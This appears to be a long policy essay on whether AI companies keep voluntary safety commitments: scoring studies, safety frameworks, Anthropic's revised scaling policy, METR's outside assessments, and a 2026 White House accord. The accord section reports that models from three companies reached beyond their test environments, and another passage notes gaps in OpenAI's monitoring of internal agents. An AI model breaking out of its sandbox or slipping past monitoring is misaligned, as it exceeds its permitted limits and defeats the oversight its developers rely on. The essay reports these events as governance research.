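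Seven companies signed in July 2023. Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, when the government published the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies promised to:

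1. test models through "internal and external red-teaming"
2. "work toward information sharing" with governments and each other
3. "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights
4. reward outsiders who report flaws, through prizes or existing bug bounty programmes
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. "publicly report" what their models can do, where they fall short and how they should be used
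7. "prioritize research on societal risks"
8. build AI "to help address society's greatest challenges"

Parts of the text are specific. The third promise limits access to model weights to people "whose job function requires it" and calls for a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who try to steal or leak the weights.

Other parts would be hard to break. A company that holds one meeting with a competitor has arguably begun to "work toward information sharing". The companies also agreed to engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate", and to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as this is "responsible". The second exception has a good reason, since a detailed report on a model's capabilities with pathogens could help an attacker, but the company decides when it applies.

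A scope clause in the July text also limits any promise that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company slightly behind the leaders could release one model after another without these promises applying. The version that companies signed in September closed much of this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

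Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk "would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

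The phrase "as appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion. They must assess risks before they deploy a model, but before and during training they must do so only "as appropriate". A developer that ran no safety tests during six months of training could say that testing was not yet appropriate. The same phrase qualifies the duties to consider outside evaluations and to consult governments about thresholds. The company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below the threshold it set.

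The promise of openness lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to its benefit to society. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and check that they follow their frameworks, so a company that uses outsiders for neither task could keep that promise by saying so.

### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

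*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company could affect its score by deciding what to publish.

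Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. This is only moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to vague promises.

The indicator for insider threats is based on the White House text, which calls for a "robust" detection programme, as strong as the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Anthropic scored 1 because it indicated in its safety framework that it had an insider risk programme, though this does not show that the programme was robust. Amazon scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of a programme specific to Nova, its main family of models. As one of the world's largest cloud computing companies, Amazon probably has some means of catching employees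 who steal data, so its 0 may only mean that it had published nothing about such a programme for Nova.

### How the 16 companies scored

The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

| Promise | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI origin | 4 | 92% |
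| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, according to the published abstract. The paper's detailed table, however, gives Palantir full marks for this promise, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

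The high score for watermarks results partly from the scoring method, which automatically gave full marks to companies that make no audio or images. Anthropic received four of its points this way. The seven companies with audio or image models averaged 84%, still the highest score for any promise. Companies that largely do not train models got no similar allowance on the promise to secure model weights, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it made little sense for them.

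The score for rewarding outsiders is probably too low. Under the White House text, a company can either set up a new reward scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one, but the checklist gives a point for each. Five companies did one of the two and scored 50%, though they arguably did all they had promised. On that reading, half of the companies kept this promise in full and the other half showed no sign of keeping it.

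Low scores for public reporting are the strongest evidence of broken promises, because the promise was to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations. However, some companies may not have released a model powerful enough for the promise to apply.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged about 43%, or 45% using the detailed table. The later group had only two months less, out of at least 15, to keep its commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Inflection, which signed in July but did not belong to the Forum, scored 37%. This pattern looks more like the selection effect in the chemical industry than like evidence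 that signing early improved companies' conduct.

### How many companies published a safety framework

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Seoul commitments a few days before the French summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty (MLex, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes frameworks from eleven of the twenty. Nvidia's framework had brought the total to twelve by December 2025, when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

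*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. The others were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two are borderline, because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A generous count of the signatories that kept the promise would therefore be fourteen.

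METR's count of twelve is the latest full count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework. The index did not cover the other six companies.

This promise was about as easy to keep as a safety promise can be. It required signatories to publish a document by a known date, and anyone could check whether they had. By the end of 2025, between 30% and 40% of them still had not published one that met the description.

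### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks and recorded which common elements each one included.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds based on capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
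| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A company that sets no capability thresholds has not necessarily broken its commitment, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk. Leaving out conditions for halting is harder to excuse, since every signatory promised to stop in the extreme case. Cohere's framework had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting. It focused on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes.

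An element that is present may still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

METR's table lists some form of accountability for all twelve companies, but their median score for risk governance in this study was 20%. A company can mention a review committee in its framework without saying who sits on it or whether it can stop a release. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for managing risk. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them.

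The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance that a new AI model will help someone build a weapon. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company could score 75%. Ignorance about AI therefore does not explain most of what is missing there, and some measures, such as appointing an auditor, need no new science.

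Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" also appear in the frameworks, often at the point where a company would have to pause development. The frameworks were supposed to make the Seoul text concrete, but they carried over its loose wording. If a framework says that a company "may consider" a pause, an outsider cannot show that the company broke its commitment by continuing development.

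### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, governance and harms that products have already caused. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

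| Company | Signed in Seoul | Has a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
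| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | 0.33 |

The experts found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some outside testers received money from the developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only OpenAI said how its outside tests related to its own staff's use of a model, disclosing that the tests finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The experts also criticized four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

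These grades do not measure whether companies kept their promises. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F for frameworks, but only Mistral had promised to publish one. The index also considers military work and whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which none of the companies had promised to do in Seoul. The broader grades may be more useful to readers who want to know how safely a company behaves, but an F does not prove bad faith.

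The overall grades can't show whether signing helps, either. The seven Seoul signatories averaged 1.45 and the other two companies 0.67, but signing is itself one of the indicators. Companies without frameworks also got some credit in that area just for having signed safety commitments, so a company can raise its grade by making a promise before it has done anything to keep it.

### Scores measure what companies disclose

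Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company scores 0 if it secures its model weights but doesn't disclose this, and 1 if it describes security measures it never put in place. Any score based on public documents can contain either error, but how likely each error is depends on the commitment.

It is quite plausible that companies protect their model weights without disclosing how, since describing the defences in detail could help a thief. The 17% average therefore probably understates how many companies protect their weights, though it doesn't measure how well they do so. For promises to delay a profitable release, the greater worry is that scores overstate compliance.

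A good score can leave out important facts. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research, although by then it had disbanded its superalignment team, reportedly without giving the team most of the computing power it had promised. The point was fair under the rules because OpenAI did publish safety research, but the rules had no way to count a broken promise reported in the press. Similarly, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

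Surveys fill some gaps but still depend on what companies report about themselves. In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described some signatories' frameworks as "substantially implemented" based on the companies' survey answers. The institute says it cannot verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

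Changes in a company's score over time have the same problem. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the 2026 index, the first edition whose survey it did not answer. Not answering may have contributed to the drop, though the experts also had serious complaints about xAI's conduct, including the use of its chatbot to make sexual images of children. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less open about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. A drop in disclosure would lower scores like Wang and colleagues' even if no developer had changed its safety practices.

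Published frameworks still have some use, because they give outsiders a standard for judging a company's conduct. Someone who later obtains a test result or a leaked memo can compare it with what the company said it would do.

### Did the promises change anything?

The Seoul deadline probably prompted some companies to publish frameworks. METR's first report, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and its list from early 2025 had eleven. Such a fast increase is hard to explain without the deadline, although companies may also have been copying each other or preparing for new laws. Anthropic had already published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

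Scores from a single date cannot show whether the promises changed how companies test and release models. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before July 2023, or similar companies that never signed. A company that already ran a bug bounty programme would get the same point as one that started a programme because of its promise.

To find out whether a company kept its commitments, an outside evaluator would need dated internal records showing when each safety test finished, what the results were, who approved the release, and what the framework required at the time. The evaluator should choose which releases to examine, because the company could otherwise offer only those that went well.

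Researchers would need the same facts for signatories and non-signatories, before and after signing, to find out whether the pledge made a difference. Suppose signatories had outsiders test 40% of their models before the pledge and 70% afterwards, while similar companies that did not sign went from 20% to 45%. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points, but the others improved by 25 without a pledge. The pledge could then account for at most about 5 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

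Researchers studying AI companies have had no equivalent of the compulsory emissions reports that King and Lenox used to compare chemical plants. They also have few companies to compare, and most of the leading Western developers have signed voluntary commitments.

Evidence from inside a single company may therefore be more useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. A company's answer to the last question would be weak evidence without supporting documents. Minutes showing that managers delayed a model's release from March to June because a test required by the framework was unfinished would be better evidence that the promise changed the company's behavior than a high score.

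## Cases in which a safety commitment became costly to an AI company

AI companies rarely publish internal minutes that could show a safety promise delaying a release. Outsiders can still learn something from cases in which keeping a promise clearly set the company back, for example by delaying a launch, raising running costs or requiring an embarrassing disclosure.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

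On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a report on the model's safety tests. It had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish a report for each significant new public model. Google told TechCrunch in early April that it considered the release "experimental", had tested the model for safety and would publish a report when the model became generally available. When it said this, Google had already opened the model to free users of its Gemini app.

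Google published a short summary on 16 April and a fuller document on 28 April, 34 days after the release, according to Time magazine. Time also reported that the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its release. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

The White House promise set no deadline for publishing a safety report, so Google's delay was not a clear breach. Competition is the most likely explanation. Rival developers were releasing new models every few weeks, and Google would have lost customers and attention if it had held Gemini back until the report was ready. Publishing the report a month later did the company very little harm. The public could see that the report was missing but could not check whether Google had finished its tests before it released Gemini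 on 25 March.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with a "High" capability for severe harm before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

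OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, criticized the clause (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

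One reasonable argument for the exception is that a company can more easily make a sincere promise if it won't have to keep waiting while a rival releases immediately. But the exception also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on the conduct of its least careful competitor. If five rivals each had an independent 20% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them did.

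The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival's model helps amateurs make a weapon, a second model with the same flaw may add little to the danger. OpenAI could then honestly conclude that it had met the condition. The public would learn of the adjustment from OpenAI and would largely have to trust its assessment of the risk.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

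Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained the best-known promise to stop. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

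The promise always had exceptions. The first version, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

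Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's general promise to pause. Time reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If Anthropic were in third place and its safeguards were not ready, the new policy would let it continue, whereas the old one would have required it to stop unless an exception applied.

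Anthropic said the AI industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

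Gan's model partly supports this argument. One developer's restraint reduced the risk, but much less than a common rule did. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the developer that paused was so much more careful than its rivals that the loss of its influence outweighed the benefit of its restraint. Anthropic may believe this of itself, but any developer could make the same case. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is of little use if a developer abandons it because of competition.

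thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the revision a broken commitment. The public could compare the old and new texts but could not tell how close Anthropic had come to having to pause under the old one. A company that rewrites a commitment before reaching that point has not formally broken it, and a checklist score would probably miss the change.

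The new policy did give outsiders more to examine, since it provides for risk reports and external reviews of them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report about the danger that Anthropic's models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to publish a corrected version.

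The 2026 policy therefore gave outsiders more to judge but reduced what the company committed to do about a bad finding. Anthropic has also kept revising it, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after Version 3.0, so an evaluator has to check which version was in force on the day of each decision.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

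In May 2025, nine months before it dropped the general promise to pause, Anthropic carried out a costly part of the same policy. The policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had this ability, so it activated the protections for the first time, although it had not established that the model needed them.

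The protections included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with such weapons. In tests earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had found that classifiers raised the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. These figures may have been higher or lower for the version Anthropic used for Opus 4.

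The promise probably made a difference, because it set the trigger in advance and gave engineers a reason to build the classifiers before the launch. Without it, managers in a hurry to release the model could more easily have waited for proof of danger.

However, these precautions also served Anthropic's own interests. Thieves who stole the model's weights could give them to a competitor, and an attack planned with Claude's help might ruin the company. The classifiers also affected few paying customers, because few of them ask about nerve agents. OpenAI took similar precautions that July when it released its ChatGPT agent.

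Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. Its changelog lists a revision dated 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, that narrowed the security standard. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, publicly criticised the change. Outsiders could test the classifiers by trying to get past them, but they had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of the security controls.

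### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

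Outsiders could check part of this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to break into its small, weakly defended test network. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

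The restriction looks more like a new decision than the fulfilment of an earlier commitment. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them only as a capability to investigate further.

Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for about two months by holding the model back, until it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, on 9 June. But self-interest could explain the decision even if the company had made no promise. A wave of attacks by Mythos users could have brought lawsuits and government intervention, and the restricted release attracted a great deal of favourable attention. If rivals really were months behind in this skill, a short wait was also less risky than in a close race. A genuine concern about attacks could also explain the decision without any promise.

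### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy also contains a threshold for the speed of its research, which the company reaches when AI accelerates its work enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours explains that Anthropic plans, by then, to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Reaching the threshold is therefore expensive, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has done so. In its August 2026 risk report, the company stated that it had not reached the threshold.

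The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined this claim from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithms, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

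In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's main benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration.

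The philosopher Toby Ord objects that an unusually large training run could explain part of the jump in scores, which would leave an acceleration of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on analysis that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the scores. Readers of the public report can't check whether he is right.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

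Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could give other developers a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

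The second reason is serious, because a detailed account of what sped up Anthropic's research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing the details.

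Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Outsiders needed the same kind of information to check OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team.

METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

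### The August report and the threshold

METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. In that version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

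Although 1.97 is less than 2, the estimates are far too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to mean much, and readers of the public report could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

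On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. METR's report may have hastened the statement. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish had already announced on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood under its policy.

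In this case, an outsider obtained many of the facts and judged them against the company's own standard. It is less clear whether the finding will change anything. When 80,000 Hours reported on the filing, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

### Access like an employee's

In October 2026, a month after it signed the White House accord promising outside audits, Anthropic offered METR broader access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

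Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. McCandlish described the study of research speed as separate from this arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's earlier review of part of the August report, was also separate and was done under older, more restrictive terms.

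| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on misalignment | The internal version of the report | It could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed | Internal data, documents and about 15 interviews | It could redact anything not already public | A majority of the most informative evidence |
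| Employee-like access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | It can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Not yet known |

Anthropic had the most power over the first review but did not use it, probably because the reviewers had seen only a report, whereas the study of research speed drew on information that competitors would want. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but it also exposes more information that the company wants to keep confidential.

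The new terms may therefore be tested most when METR next wants to publish something about the speed of research. Estimates of algorithmic progress are neither customer data nor legal advice, but if Anthropic can still remove them as details of model architecture, the public may learn little more than it did in November.

METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-like access. Anthropic is planning two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier could publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest would carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier.

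Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. However, Anthropic selected METR and made the offer voluntarily, while a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss its inspectors.

OpenAI has promised a similar approach. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had become more open during them. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish findings promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

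Other companies have also let METR in for shorter projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic to assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps, and OpenAI replied that it had fixed those affecting its production systems, but METR had not verified this.

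### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees feeling free to talk to it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. At OpenAI, contact with METR became part of a dispute over the dismissal of three safety researchers.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

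The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reason to restrict what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. An outsider would need to see the investigation's findings, the messages in question and the rules OpenAI had given staff for dealing with METR to judge the dismissals. Even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators unless those rules are clear.

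### What a few selected cases can prove

This section covers only cases that became public, and whether a case becomes public may depend on whether the company kept its promise. Suppose AI companies had made 100 costly promises and kept 80 of them. If reporters learned of 16 of the 20 broken promises but only 8 of the 80 kept ones, two thirds of the known cases would be failures. If companies instead publicised 40 of the kept promises and hid all but 2 of the broken ones, fewer than 5% of the known cases would be failures. Counting known cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often companies keep costly promises.

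A single case can still disprove a general claim. The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies never follow their safety policies when doing so is a burden. Anthropic revised its policy nine months later, which disproves the idea that a published promise to pause will always remain in place until it is needed.

Motives are harder to establish, because that requires a case in which a promise clearly conflicts with the company's interests. Comparing one company's decisions helps a little. Anthropic kept a promise that required it to give up some computing power, but rewrote one that might have made it fall behind competitors. This suggests that it keeps its promises only when the sacrifice is small enough, but two decisions are not much evidence, and competition had intensified by the time it made the second.

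METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to find internal records of cases in which the policy stopped managers from releasing a model too early. They would also have to look for cases in which managers released one anyway.

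## Who can enforce an AI company's pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks on its frontier models:

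1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets any faults fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
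4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that managers fix the faults.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that the clause about breaking into systems followed incidents in which models from three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, reached beyond their test environments.

Banks check themselves in a similar way, but a public supervisor also inspects and can punish them. The accord has no supervisor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint an auditor or set a testing method either, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what counts as a working control. The auditor reports to the company's board, and neither the auditor nor the board has to publish anything. A company that does nothing faces no penalty. The accord also provides no money, so each company presumably pays its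 own auditor, which may want its contract renewed.

When asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump also doubted outsiders could do much better than the companies, because the models are so complex. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside inspection is difficult but possible.

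Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start", and the signatories acknowledged in the text that turning the four steps into law might make sense. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves questions unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions.

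California has already turned similar promises into law, which supports the defenders' argument. But Duball reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so federal politicians have no agreed plan to build on this start.

### The first deadlines

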